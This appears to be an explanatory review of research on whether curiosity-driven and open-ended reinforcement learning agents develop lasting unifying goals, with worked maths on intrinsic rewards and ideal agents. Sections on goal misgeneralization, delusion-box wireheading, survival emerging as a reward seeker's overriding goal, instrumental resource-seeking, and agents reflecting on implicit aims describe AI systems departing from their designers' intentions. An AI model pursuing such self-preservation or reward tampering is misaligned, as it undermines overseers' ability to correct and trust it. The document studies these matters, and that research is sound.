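# Do agents trained to explore develop unifying goals? The evidence from curiosity and open-endedness research

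## What goal unification means and why exploratory agents bear on it

Researchers train exploratory agents to seek out new situations, to learn for its own sake, or to master an ever-wider range of tasks. Most artificial agents get one job, such as winning at chess, but the designers of an exploratory agent leave open what it will spend its time on. It might settle on a few lasting aims that give its other activities a purpose, or it might keep collecting unrelated novelties and drop each one when it stops being new.

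Goal unification is the process by which an agent's separate activities come to serve one or a few lasting aims. These aims are called unifying goals, and they explain why the agent chooses, orders and drops its other activities. For example, a person who learns Spanish, saves money and turns down a promotion to move to Chile has a unifying goal, while someone who takes up Spanish, then juggling, then chess, each for as long as it is fun, may not.

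### Reinforcement learning in a maze

Many exploratory agents use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. For example, the agent might be a simulated mouse in a grid maze with one piece of cheese. At each step the mouse observes the maze and moves one square. The rule that turns observations into moves is its policy. Reaching the cheese yields a reward of 1, and every other step yields 0. Each run, called an episode, ends when the mouse gets the cheese or runs out of steps, and then the program resets the maze. Over thousands of episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that moves that led to the cheese become more likely.

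The algorithm works to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, cheese on the fourth step is worth 0.9³, about 0.73, and cheese on the tenth step is worth about 0.39, so training favours short routes. The discount factor also limits how far ahead an agent benefits from preparing. A reward on the fiftieth step is worth about 0.006 when γ is 0.9 and about 0.61 when γ is 0.99. An agent trained at the lower setting has almost no incentive to start anything that brings a reward only fifty steps later. If it shows no long projects, the discount factor alone may explain why. Resets have a similar effect, because work done in one episode usually brings no reward in the next.

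Cheese is an extrinsic reward because it marks success at a task that someone set from outside. If the mouse is instead rewarded for entering squares it has seldom visited, with a bonus that shrinks at each visit, the reward is intrinsic because it is computed from the mouse's own experience. According to the survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), an extrinsic reward comes from a fixed function of the environment that doesn't depend on the agent's history, so the hundredth piece of cheese earns the same reward as the first. The survey also distinguishes the source of a motivation from the reason the agent acts on it. A mouse that carried its own cheese detector and rewarded itself for finding cheese would have an internal source of motivation, but the motivation would still be extrinsic.

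### Three marks of a unifying goal

A useful definition of goal unification has to be one that an agent could fail to meet. The reward hypothesis, a standard tenet of reinforcement learning, is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward number. On that reading, every reinforcement learner has exactly one goal from the day its designer writes the reward function. Utility theory has the same problem, because someone can write down a utility function that is maximised by any given behaviour, even a random walk. Three observable signs of unification avoid this problem because an agent can lack them.

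The first is persistence across time and resets. We can test for it by putting the mouse in a new maze and seeing whether it goes after the same thing. An aim that survives a reset has to be stored either in the policy, which carries over between episodes, or in a memory that the designers let the agent keep. Persistence alone is weak evidence, though, since a policy that always turns left is persistent too.

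Means-end dependence is a stronger relation, in which an agent does one thing because it helps with another and would stop if it no longer helped. Suppose the maze has locked doors and the mouse collects keys. If an experimenter removes the locks and the mouse still collects keys after it has had time to learn that they open nothing, then either it was not collecting them to get to the cheese or habit has taken over. The order in which an agent learns skills doesn't show whether one is a means to another. An agent may learn to walk before it learns to jump simply because jumping is harder, without ever walking in order to jump.

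The third mark of a unifying goal is that it controls which new activities the agent takes up or refuses. If the mouse has such a goal, it may try a lever it has never seen, but it should stop once the lever proves useless for that goal, even if there is still much to discover about it. This is where exploratory agents seem most likely to fail, because their training rewarded novelty. People disagree about whether a standing taste for novelty could itself count as the unifying goal.

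Shared subgoals can mislead an observer about the first two marks. According to the instrumental convergence hypothesis, agents with quite different final goals tend to pursue similar intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources, because resources help with almost anything. So an agent that hoards keys in every maze may have one lasting goal or a different goal each time.

### Four places where a goal might be

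Researchers who ask whether "the agent" has a goal can mean several things. A goal might be in any of these:

- the designer's training signal, such as a point for cheese or a bonus for new squares;
- the wider training system, meaning whatever chooses the mazes, sets the practice goals or stores earlier solutions;
- the trained policy, meaning what the agent steers towards once training is over;
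- an agent running with memory, where notes and plans from earlier work can hold an aim that the policy alone does not contain.

A goal can be present in one of these and absent from another, and there is good experimental evidence that the training signal and the policy can differ in this way. The best-known case is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs through a level to a coin at the far end. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts it, the agent received a reward if and only if it collected the coin, so the designers had specified the goal correctly. But the agent learned to go to the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

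*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines this failure, goal misgeneralization, for an agent trained on a reward R, the intended objective. It occurs if the agent earns little of R in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward R′, its behavioural objective. An agent that simply becomes incapable in a new environment also earns little of R, so the paper adds a test for goal-directed behaviour. The test compares two probabilities of the path τ that the agent followed: p_agt(τ), under a mixture of agents pursuing various objectives, and p_dev(τ), under a mixture of "devices" that just run some policy. If p_agt is higher on average, the behaviour counts as goal-directed. The test doesn't depend on the training reward, so in principle a researcher could apply it to an agent trained to explore, though it wouldn't show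 whether the agent would keep pursuing the same objective over time.

We cannot tell which goal the agent has learned by watching it during training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines a training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the trained agent takes the action with the highest expected reward in every state it met in training. For CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. For a mouse rewarded for reaching new squares, the set could plausibly be larger, because heading for unvisited squares, heading for the far wall and never standing still may all produce the same moves in the training mazes.

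The remedy is to build situations in which the candidate goals require different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this in two environments where a mouse is meant to reach cheese. The proxy goal, which the policy might learn to pursue instead, is the corner of the maze in one environment and a dish in the other. The experimenters never used either proxy in training. Afterwards, they scored the policies on the proxy in levels where it was separate from the cheese, giving a point for the first arrival in the corner or for collecting the dish. The proxy scores mirrored the cheese scores, which the paper takes as a sign that the policies were still competent in those levels and were pursuing the proxy. These agents had a single extrinsic task, so the result doesn't directly show whether exploratory agents unify their goals. It does establish that a policy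 can pursue a goal that was never itself rewarded, and it provides a way to detect such a goal.

The wider training system matters most for autotelic agents, which generate their own goals and judge their own success. In the classical setup, the reward function is part of the environment. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes an autotelic agent as containing its own reward function, together with a sampler that picks a goal at the start of each training episode. Each goal consists of a code that identifies it and a reward function that measures success at it. The policy takes the current state and the goal's code as inputs and produces the next action. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this a goal-conditioned policy. Such a policy can be excellent at both stacking blocks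 and opening drawers, depending on the goal it is given, and have no preference between them. If anything in the system favours some goals over others for a lasting reason, it is the sampler. An observer who saw a steady progression from easy stacks to tall ones could wrongly attribute it to an ambition in the policy when the sampler's code produced it.

### Soares's argument that long tasks require wanting

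One argument for expecting AI systems to develop lasting aims that no designer gave them comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In 2023 Soares claimed that the AI of the time was bad at long tasks and lacked anything much like desire, and that these were more or less the same fact.

Soares uses "want" in what he calls the behaviourist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whatever goes on inside it. He argues, roughly, that the world in which long tasks take place is too large and surprising for a complete plan, which would need a branch for every way things might turn out, so something will go wrong along the way. A system that switches to a new target whenever that happens will not reliably hit its original one. A system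 that does succeed must therefore keep returning to some target, which means that it wants that target in the behaviourist sense. Soares also claims, with less argument by his own account, that the target need not be the one the designers trained for, just as evolution selected humans for leaving descendants but humans invented birth control.

If Soares is right, an agent that chases every novelty cannot do long tasks, and training that makes explorers better at long tasks should also make them less distractible. The nearest thing to a research programme on this is *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, by Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, which hypothesises that "persistence" and "adaptability" are among the capabilities upstream of robust autonomous performance. That fits Soares's first claim. But persistence at a task set by an evaluator is a skill, and an agent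 could have it without any settled view about what to pursue when nobody has set a task.

Critics pointed to much the same gap in the comments on Soares's post. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, pointed out that a system good at answering "which action would maximise X?" may be just as good at answering the question for Y. Whoever writes the prompt then controls what the system "wants", whereas arguments about AI risk need a kind of wanting that people cannot change so easily. A simple reply to the point about plans too big to write out in advance is that the question can be asked again at each step. Another commenter observed that a chess program makes excellent long plans but does nothing if someone tips over the board. A third distinguished being able to pursue goals from having one, since a person can pursue many projects without devoting their whole life to a single objective.

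Defenders answered that the critics had considered only the model and not the system around it. A language model may be indifferent among goals while the larger system, which repeatedly prompts it for the next step towards X, steers persistently towards X. This seems right, and it is a case where an agent running with memory has a goal that its policy lacks. But Soares's argument, if sound, yields only one target per long task. Unification is a stronger conclusion that requires a target that holds across tasks, and the argument does not establish one.

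### Unification by reflection

Some alignment researchers suggest a different process that might supply that step. An agent on a long job breaks it into subgoals, and after finishing each one it has to work out what the subgoal was for. The researchers suggest that a capable language-model agent could follow this chain past the user's task to aims that exist only implicitly in its trained weights, and try to decide what they are. Open-ended aims compete for time and effort, so an agent that noticed this would have a reason to rank them. If it also noticed that its aims might change, it would have a reason to record the ranking for its later self.

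The suggestion is speculative, and its proponents allow that an agent might instead conclude that it has no overarching aim and needs none. Reinforcement learning on long tasks discourages agents from switching goals partway through, because doing so usually means failing the task, but it also rewards careful thought about what a goal requires. As of September 2025, a proponent who had looked for experiments on what happens when models reason about their own goals had found only anecdotes about long conversations.

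### What each expectation predicts

If exploratory agents unify their goals, an agent placed in a large world of tools, locked rooms and odd machinery should try many activities at first and then narrow them. It should abandon a tool that is no longer useful, ignore new machinery that does not help, and return to the same aim after a reset. If exploratory agents do not unify their goals, novelty or ease of learning should predict the agent's choices at every stage, and removing the later use of a skill should not affect whether the agent practises it.

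An intermediate outcome is also possible, in which an agent's behaviour is tightly organised within a task but not between tasks. Christiano's reply makes this rather likely for language-model agents. One commenter on Soares's post described many human wants in similar terms, as small businesses that open while there is profit in them and close without a struggle. Another replied that the owner of a pie shop presumably wants money or standing throughout, and that those wants are very persistent. Both accounts are consistent with a record of shops opening and closing, so to tell them apart an experimenter would have to change how profitable the shops are and see which ones close.

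The timing differs too. On Soares's account, steadiness should grow with skill at long tasks and could show up within a single long episode. Unification by reflection needs an agent that can reason about its aims and remember its conclusions, so an experiment that wipes the agent's memory every few minutes would probably miss it.

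## What the reward formulas for curiosity predict

An exploratory agent's reward formula gives some indication of which of these outcomes to expect. If the reward for an activity shrinks as the agent gets used to it, the agent should move on to another. But the formula shows only what training favours, because a trained policy can end up pursuing something other than its reward, as happened in CoinRun.

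A first-order goal is a particular thing an agent tries to bring about, such as reaching a ledge or stacking five blocks. A meta-level drive is a standing tendency to prefer activities for a general property, such as being new or improving the agent's skill. Each of the five rewards below expresses a meta-level drive as a formula. The formula stays the same throughout training, but the first-order goals it favours may change.

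### Visit counts and prediction error

The simplest intrinsic reward is the visit bonus from the maze example. One common version is

R = 1 / N(s′)

where s′ is the state the agent has just entered and N(s′) is the number of times it has been there, counting this one. The first visit to a square earns 1, the second 0.5 and the tenth 0.1. The mouse does best by heading for the squares it has visited least, so over time it evens out its visits. In a maze of 100 squares, each square has had about 100 visits after 10,000 steps, and another visit earns about 0.01. No square remains a favourite.

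Counting visits works badly in large worlds. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* points out that an agent with a huge number of possible states effectively never returns to the same one. If the mouse saw through a camera, every slight change of light would make a new state, every count would stay at one, and nothing would ever become boring. Researchers address this with pseudo-counts, which extend visit counts to states that resemble earlier ones without matching them exactly.

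Prediction error is a reward for surprise. The agent has a world model, which is a learned predictor of what it will observe next, and it earns

r = −log p(next observation | present observation, action)

where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2, the reward comes out in bits. If the mouse pulls a lever and gets a result to which its model gave a one-in-eight chance, it earns 3 bits. Once the model gives that result a probability of 0.99, the same pull earns about 0.01 bits.

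Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained game-playing agents on this reward alone. They computed it as the squared distance between the predicted and actual observations, after a neural network had condensed each image into a shorter list of features. They note that such bonuses are bound to change during training, because novelty wears off. To keep learning stable, they divided the rewards by a running estimate of how much the agent's returns varied. This division also scales the rewards back up when they all shrink together, so the agent still has a strong incentive to seek whatever is least predictable.

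From the start, curiosity rewards were meant to wear off. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an earlier design that rewarded a controller whenever the world model's predictions were wrong. As the model learns, the reward for any given sequence of actions falls, and the controller gets "bored" and turns to parts of the world that the model still cannot predict.

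A fading reward also affects whether an agent avoids death. Burda and colleagues removed the signal that tells an agent an episode has ended, so dying in a game became an ordinary transition, which the agent has reason to avoid only if what follows is boring. The formula gives survival no value of its own, but survival can help the agent reach further surprises, since death usually sends the player back to a familiar starting point.

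### Why noise captures prediction error

Suppose the lever flips a fair coin, and the mouse sees the result. Even a perfect model gives heads a probability of one half, so every flip earns the mouse a reward of 1 bit. The reward for everything learnable in the maze keeps shrinking, so flipping the coin eventually earns the most.

The survey shows where this comes from by starting with an ideal reward for learning about the world, which is, on average,

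log p_true(next observation) − log p_model(next observation)

Here p_true is the probability under the world's actual dynamics and p_model is the probability under the agent's current model. Once the agent has learned that the coin is fair, both terms are −1 bit and the difference is zero. Prediction error keeps only the second term. This doesn't change the reward in a deterministic world, where the true probability of whatever happens is 1 and the first term is therefore zero. But in a random world, the agent keeps earning reward for uncertainty that learning cannot remove.

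Anything too complicated for the agent's world model creates the same trap as true randomness. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives the example of a robot that finds it can run fast into a wall. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would take perfect knowledge of the robot's body and the wall, so the robot might keep crashing.

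One partial remedy is to predict only the features of the scene that the agent's actions affect. Designers can get these features by training a network to infer each action from the observations before and after it. Leaves blowing outside the window don't help with that inference, so the network isn't trained to represent them. But this remedy fails when the agent's own action produces the noise, as with the lever. Burda and colleagues later demonstrated this failure with a virtual television that the agent could control.

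A captured agent could show all three marks of a unifying goal even though its designers would regard it as broken. It might return to the coin after every reset, learn to open doors in its way, and ignore new machinery that was less surprising. Steady behaviour in an agent trained on prediction error is therefore not good evidence of unification until someone has checked for a source of noise.

### Information gain and learning progress

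Information gain rewards the agent for changing its mind about how the world works. If Φ stands for the possible models of the world and h for the agent's history so far, the reward for seeing s′ after taking action a in state s is

R = D_KL( p(Φ | h, s, a, s′) ‖ p(Φ | h) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new beliefs have moved from the old ones. Suppose the mouse thinks it equally likely that a lever always opens a door and that it never does. The first pull shows which is true and earns 1 bit, and the second earns nothing. Flipping a coin that the mouse knows to be fair also earns nothing, because no result would change its beliefs. If the list of possible models is finite and the agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, the total reward it can expect over its lifetime is at most its initial uncertainty, so the reward has to run out.

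This reward takes a lot of computation because the agent has to track its uncertainty over a whole space of models. A common substitute is to train several models and reward the agent where their predictions differ. The predictions converge as the models see more data, even for the coin, where they all approach even odds.

Learning progress is a cheaper way to a similar end. It rewards the fall in prediction error:

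LP = average error some time ago − average error now

The agent earns no reward for noise, because its error there may be high but doesn't fall. It also earns none for an activity it has mastered, because its error is already near zero. It is rewarded only for what it is getting better at. The survey explains that this ought to work because, with enough further experience, the agent's later model approaches the true one, so the gap between its earlier and later models approximates the ideal reward above. In practice the agent has only a limited sample of errors, and a lucky run on a noisy activity can look like improvement, so implementations average over many attempts.

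Schmidhuber's 1991 system was an early version. It contained a second network that estimated how reliable the world model was, and it rewarded the controller for changes in that reliability. In a world of 100 states, some of which behaved randomly, the model's error on the predictable parts fell up to 10 times faster than under random search, because the agent had concentrated on the states where it could still learn something.

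In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) turns this into a general theory based on data compression. The intrinsic reward is the number of bits by which a learning step shortens the agent's description of its whole history. For example, suppose the mouse has watched a lamp flash red and green in turn 1,000 times. Before it notices the pattern, it needs about 1,000 bits to record the colours. Afterwards it might need 50 bits to store the rule, so noticing the pattern earns it 950 bits, and further flashes earn nothing. Schmidhuber had earlier written, in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), that "known beauty is boring" and that how interesting something is depends on how fast it is becoming more beautiful.

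The theory requires the agent to test its old and new models on the same history. Otherwise it could earn a reward by moving from hard data to easy data without learning anything.

Schmidhuber also gives an example in which a fading reward supports a stable rule of behaviour. A room contains red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn, and the blue boxes hold noise. The agent loses interest in each pattern once it has learned it, but it can still learn the policy of opening the next unopened red box. Its first-order goal changes with every box, but the policy can stay the same while red boxes remain.

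### Turnover in Oudeyer's robots

Oudeyer and colleagues wanted a robot rewarded for learning progress to move through increasingly difficult activities, much as infants progress from rolling over to crawling. They ran into a version of the easy-data problem. If a robot compares its latest errors with its previous ones regardless of what it was doing, it counts a switch from gripping objects, where it makes large errors, to something easier as progress. It earns rewards for the switch itself, so it would keep switching between activities. An observer could mistake this for evidence that curiosity prevents agents from developing a unifying goal, when the cause is a flaw in how the robot measures progress.

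Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, avoids this by dividing the robot's experience into regions, each with its own predictor and list of errors. The robot measures progress only within a region, typically by comparing smoothed average errors 15 attempts apart. Separate predictors also protect the robot from forgetting one skill while it learns another. A forgetful robot could presumably be rewarded for relearning the same skill again and again, which would be an exception to the rule that learning rewards fade.

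In the first experiment, a simulated wheeled robot shared a room with a toy that responded to sounds the robot made. Sounds in one frequency range made the toy move at random. Sounds in a second range made it jump to the robot, so the distance between them was easy to predict. Sounds in a third range made it stop, so the distance depended on how the robot drove. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on making the toy jump. When it had mastered that, it switched to the sounds that made the toy stop and practised driving. It mostly avoided the random range throughout.

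The second experiment put an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys to bite and bash. In a typical run, the robot first looked around, then bit and bashed in all directions, and later aimed its bites and bashes at the right toys. This full sequence appeared in 34% of 200 simulations based on data from the real robot. Nobody had programmed biting or bashing as a task, but every simulated robot had a period of repeated successful biting, and 78% had one of successful bashing.

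These results are good evidence for turnover, but they could not have shown means-end dependence. Oudeyer and colleagues first state the robots' aim as a discounted sum of future learning progress, then simplify it so that the robots maximise only the progress they expect from the next action. They also let every toy come to rest before a robot acted again, so one action could not set up another. The robots moved from easy activities to harder ones because the easy ones produced learning progress sooner.

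Neither restriction is part of the theory. Schmidhuber's 1991 formula already sums discounted future rewards. His 2010 version counts rewards over the agent's whole remaining life, and he advises avoiding discounting where possible. The learning algorithm is left to trade small rewards now against larger ones later. Schmidhuber adds that a good algorithm must also predict that the reward for a new regularity will decline once the agent has learned it.

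### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. The formula for the empowerment of a state s is

𝔈(s) = max over p(a) of I(S′; A | s)

where A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and S′ is what it observes afterwards. I is the mutual information, which is the number of bits that the action reveals about the later observation. Taking the maximum over all ways of choosing actions gives the channel capacity, a term from the theory of communication for the most information a channel can carry.

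In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. Suppose the mouse can move in four directions or stay put. On open floor it can reach five squares in one step, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a dead end it can stay put or back out, which gives 1 bit, and in a sealed cell it can only stay put, which gives 0 bits. In two steps on open floor it can reach 13 squares, which gives about 3.7 bits.

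This formula does not depend on what the agent has already seen or learned. A central junction in an unchanging maze is worth as much on the hundredth visit as on the first. In that respect, empowerment is more like an extrinsic reward than like curiosity. Salge and colleagues say that it is not designed for exploration, and that an agent in a highly empowered state would be content even if it knew little about the rest of the world. The agent's estimate of its empowerment will change as its world model improves, but there is no reason for the estimate to fall to zero. The agent also gains no reward from noise such as a coin flip, because the outcome does not depend on which action it took.

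The predicted long-run behaviour is quite different. The agent should find a state with many options, stay near it, and avoid getting stuck or dying, since Salge and colleagues equate death with zero empowerment. It should pick up a key if the key opens a door to more squares, and ignore the key if someone removes the lock. Keeping its options open would be a persistent aim that its other activities serve.

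The way of choosing actions that achieves the maximum is used only to score the state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) also stresses this for a newer version of the measure, in which the agent can react to what it sees along the way. So the formula doesn't determine whether an empowered mouse uses its options or sits still. The formula's predictions also depend heavily on what the designers choose to count. For example, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* applies the measure only to the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control.

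In that 2026 paper, a "sensor" picks out those parts, so a mouse whose sensor covers only its own position gains nothing from being able to switch on lamps. The number of steps also matters, because a key adds no options if its door is too far away to reach in that many steps. According to the survey, empowerment had no known successful use for exploration in complex environments as of 2023.

Empowerment also worsens the problem of shared subgoals, because an empowerment maximiser pursues as a final goal what other agents pursue only as a means.

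### A worked example with five activities

A small example shows when a reward for learning produces means-end dependence and when it doesn't. An agent practises one activity per step and earns its learning progress. Activity A is noise, with an error that stays at 0.9. The agent has already mastered B. Activity C is a learnable skill with an error of 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ after n practices, so the next practice earns

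0.8 × 0.9ⁿ − 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ⁺¹ = 0.08 × 0.9ⁿ

The first practice of C earns 0.08. The reward then shrinks by a tenth each time and first falls below 0.01 at n = 20. An agent rewarded for prediction error would choose A and stay there, because A's reward of 0.9 is higher than any reward from C. The learning-progress agent chooses C, since A and B earn it nothing, but its incentive to continue gradually fades.

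We can add an activity D, a large supply of hard puzzles that each earn 0.3. D unlocks once C's error is under 0.2, which takes 14 practices (the error is about 0.203 after 13 and 0.183 after 14). The agent practises C until D unlocks, then moves to D. An agent that knew nothing about D would have done the same, because C was the most rewarding activity available until then, so this behaviour doesn't show that the agent learned C in order to reach D.

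Activity E separates the two explanations. It is a large box of easy puzzles that each earn 0.1, slightly more than C.

| Activity | Error at the start | Reward for the next practice |
|---|---|---|
| A: noise | 0.9 | 0 |
| B: mastered skill | 0 | 0 |
| C: learnable skill | 0.8 | 0.08, then shrinking |
| D: hard puzzles, locked at first | 0.3 per puzzle | 0.3 once unlocked |
| E: easy puzzles | 0.1 per puzzle | 0.1 |

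A short-sighted agent, which looks only at the next reward, takes E for as long as the puzzles last and never unlocks D unless it sometimes acts at random. A far-sighted agent compares whole plans. Over the next H steps, E earns 0.1 × H. Practising C 14 times earns about 0.617, and spending the remaining steps on D brings the total to 0.617 + 0.3 × (H − 14). If the agent looks 17 steps ahead, E earns more, 1.70 compared with 1.52. At 18 steps the other plan earns slightly more, 1.82 compared with 1.80, and at 50 steps it earns about 11.4 compared with 5. A discount factor limits foresight more gradually, but it can change the agent's choice in the same way.

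The far-sighted agent's practice of C passes the test for means-end dependence because, if an experimenter permanently sealed D and the agent learned of this, it should drop C at once and turn to E. The short-sighted agent's behaviour would not change. An agent rewarded for visit counts would rotate through A, B, C and E, and unlock D after about 56 steps without having aimed at it.

Besides foresight, the agent needs some reason to expect that D will be worth the wait. It may have learned this from unlocking similar activities before, much as the agent in Schmidhuber's example can learn that unopened red boxes are worth opening. An agent without such experience would probably choose E however far ahead it looked.

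Even the far-sighted agent does not acquire a lasting goal. It abandons C once D is open, because practicing C again would yield a reward of only about 0.018, and it will abandon D when the hard puzzles run out. The formulas for visit counts, information gain and learning progress therefore predict that first-order goals will keep replacing one another, as does the formula for prediction error when there is no noise to hold the agent's attention. They predict that the agent will pursue one of these goals as a means to another only if it looks far enough ahead for the later reward to justify the preparation.

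## Proofs about ideal agents that seek information

In the example with five activities, the agent practised a dull skill for later puzzles only if it looked at least 18 steps ahead. Theorists can remove the limit on how far ahead an agent looks by studying ideal agents, which have unlimited computing power and make no reasoning errors. Nobody can build such an agent, but proofs about one show what pursuing an objective would lead to without these limits.

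### AIXI and the knowledge-seeking agent

The standard ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* describes it as combining decision theory, which finds the best action given known odds, with Solomonoff induction, which learns unknown odds. AIXI treats every computer program as a possible description of its world. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI discards programs that contradict its observations. At each step it picks the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over the remaining programs.

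AIXI's aims come from whoever sets the reward. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, objected that an agent with such a teacher is not fully autonomous, and proposed one whose only aim is to find out which world it is in. In the simplest version its utility is

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where h is the history so far and ρ(h) is the total starting weight of all the worlds that are consistent with it. Suppose the mouse knows that it is in one of eight equally likely mazes. If a lever works in four of them and not in the others, pulling it rules out half the mazes and raises the mouse's utility from −1 to −0.5. Two more tests that good bring it to −0.125, and then there is nothing left to learn. The agent cares only about how much it will know a fixed number of steps from now, so it will walk down a dull corridor to reach a room full of levers.

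Like a reward for prediction error, this utility draws the agent to noise, because every coin flip the agent watches lowers ρ(h). Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) fixed this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* by using information gain as the utility instead.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states the main convergence result. In any deterministic world that a computer program could generate, the value of the knowledge seeker's policy, measured in information, converges with probability 1 to the best value possible. The information-gain version also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, unlike AIXI, which generally learns only the results of the actions it takes.

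The result assumes that the agent's list of hypotheses includes the true world and gives it a weight above zero. It also restricts the agent's horizon. Orseau's proof covers one class of horizons, and Leike and Hutter use a finite lifetime. Even for a nearly optimal knowledge seeker, an ordinary computer program can only make a series of guesses at the agent's next action. The guesses eventually settle on a right answer, but nobody can tell when they have settled.

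A knowledge seeker would pass the test for means-end dependence because it would collect keys only while there was something left to learn behind the doors. But Orseau wrote the aim into the agent's definition, so the proofs cannot show an aim developing.

### Agents that can fake their own observations

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what ideal agents would do if they could tamper with their own senses. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the world and rewrites each observation according to a program the agent supplies.

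An agent that maximises a reward signal will use the box to set the signal to its maximum of 1. Suppose it gives probability P to the box being there and, if the box is there, expects an average reward of r̄ from leaving it alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent assumes perfect rewards in a world without a box. So the agent will use the box if P is above 1/(2 − r̄), which is about 0.67 when r̄ is 0.5 and 0.91 when r̄ is 0.9.

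The knowledge seeker has no such incentive. It wrote the box's program itself, so the faked observations cannot help it distinguish between possible worlds that contain a delusion box. Using the box all the time would only hide the real observations that could help.

Ring and Orseau then let the world read and overwrite the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal. In the case they analyse, the reward seeker either keeps its original code or becomes a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and receives no reward. While the box is running, the reward seeker receives a reward of 1 at every step if its code is intact and less than 1 otherwise. An agent whose only aim is to preserve its code has the same utility function, so the two behave identically.

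| Agent | What it maximises | Use of the delusion box | Behaviour once it is mortal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | Reward signal | Sets the reward to 1 | Same as an agent that only wants to survive |
| Goal seeker | Reaching a goal once, and soon | Fakes the evidence of success | Finds safety and then uses the box, or pursues the real goal |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions | Feeds itself a predictable sequence | Close to a survival agent, but blind to threats while it uses the box |
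| Knowledge seeker | Worlds ruled out | Does not use it consistently | Protects itself in order to keep learning |

Survival becomes the reward seeker's unifying goal, organising everything it does, even though its reward was not defined in terms of survival. The knowledge seeker also protects its code, because a simpleton cannot choose what to investigate. But staying intact earns it nothing unless it also learns something, so survival remains a means to learning, and the agent should accept some danger for a large enough discovery.

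These results are weaker than the convergence theorem. Ring and Orseau offer them as "statements" with "arguments", and several concern agents that already know the true world. Their knowledge seeker is also the simple version, which would be drawn to noise in a random world. Curiosity is also not the only protection against self-deception. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its raw observations. An agent that wants there to be cheese in the maze, according to its best model, gains nothing from a fake picture of cheese. This requires an accurate model, though an agent without one would have simpler problems than self-deception.

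### When exploration ends in ruin

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a bleaker result about agents that explore to earn reward. They consider asymptotically optimal agents, whose expected reward in every computable world approaches the most that any policy could earn from the agent's current position. They also assume that the true world has no "heaven", a state of affairs in which the agent's prospects come arbitrarily close to maximal reward forever. Under those conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent.

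One such event is the agent's own destruction. If destruction becomes inaccessible, the agent no longer gets any recognisable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could lose that opportunity only by losing most of its other powers too.

The proof depends on a lemma that such an agent must "try everything" infinitely often. Suppose the mouse has pulled a red lever ten times and got nothing. There is a computable world that matches everything it has seen, but in which the eleventh pull brings maximal reward forever. A mouse that never pulled the lever again would miss that reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after any number of pulls and to any longer sequence of actions. If the dangerous sequence has at least a 1% chance of destroying the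 mouse each time, the mouse has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

The lemma is directly relevant to the third mark of a unifying goal, which is that the goal controls which activities the agent refuses. An asymptotically optimal agent never refuses any activity permanently. It may come to experiment very rarely, but it will always return to the red lever.

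The theorem does not apply to AIXI because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky one gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. Trying the risky action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the safe action. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever give 1 falls to 1 in 103. One more try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent takes the safe action from then on.

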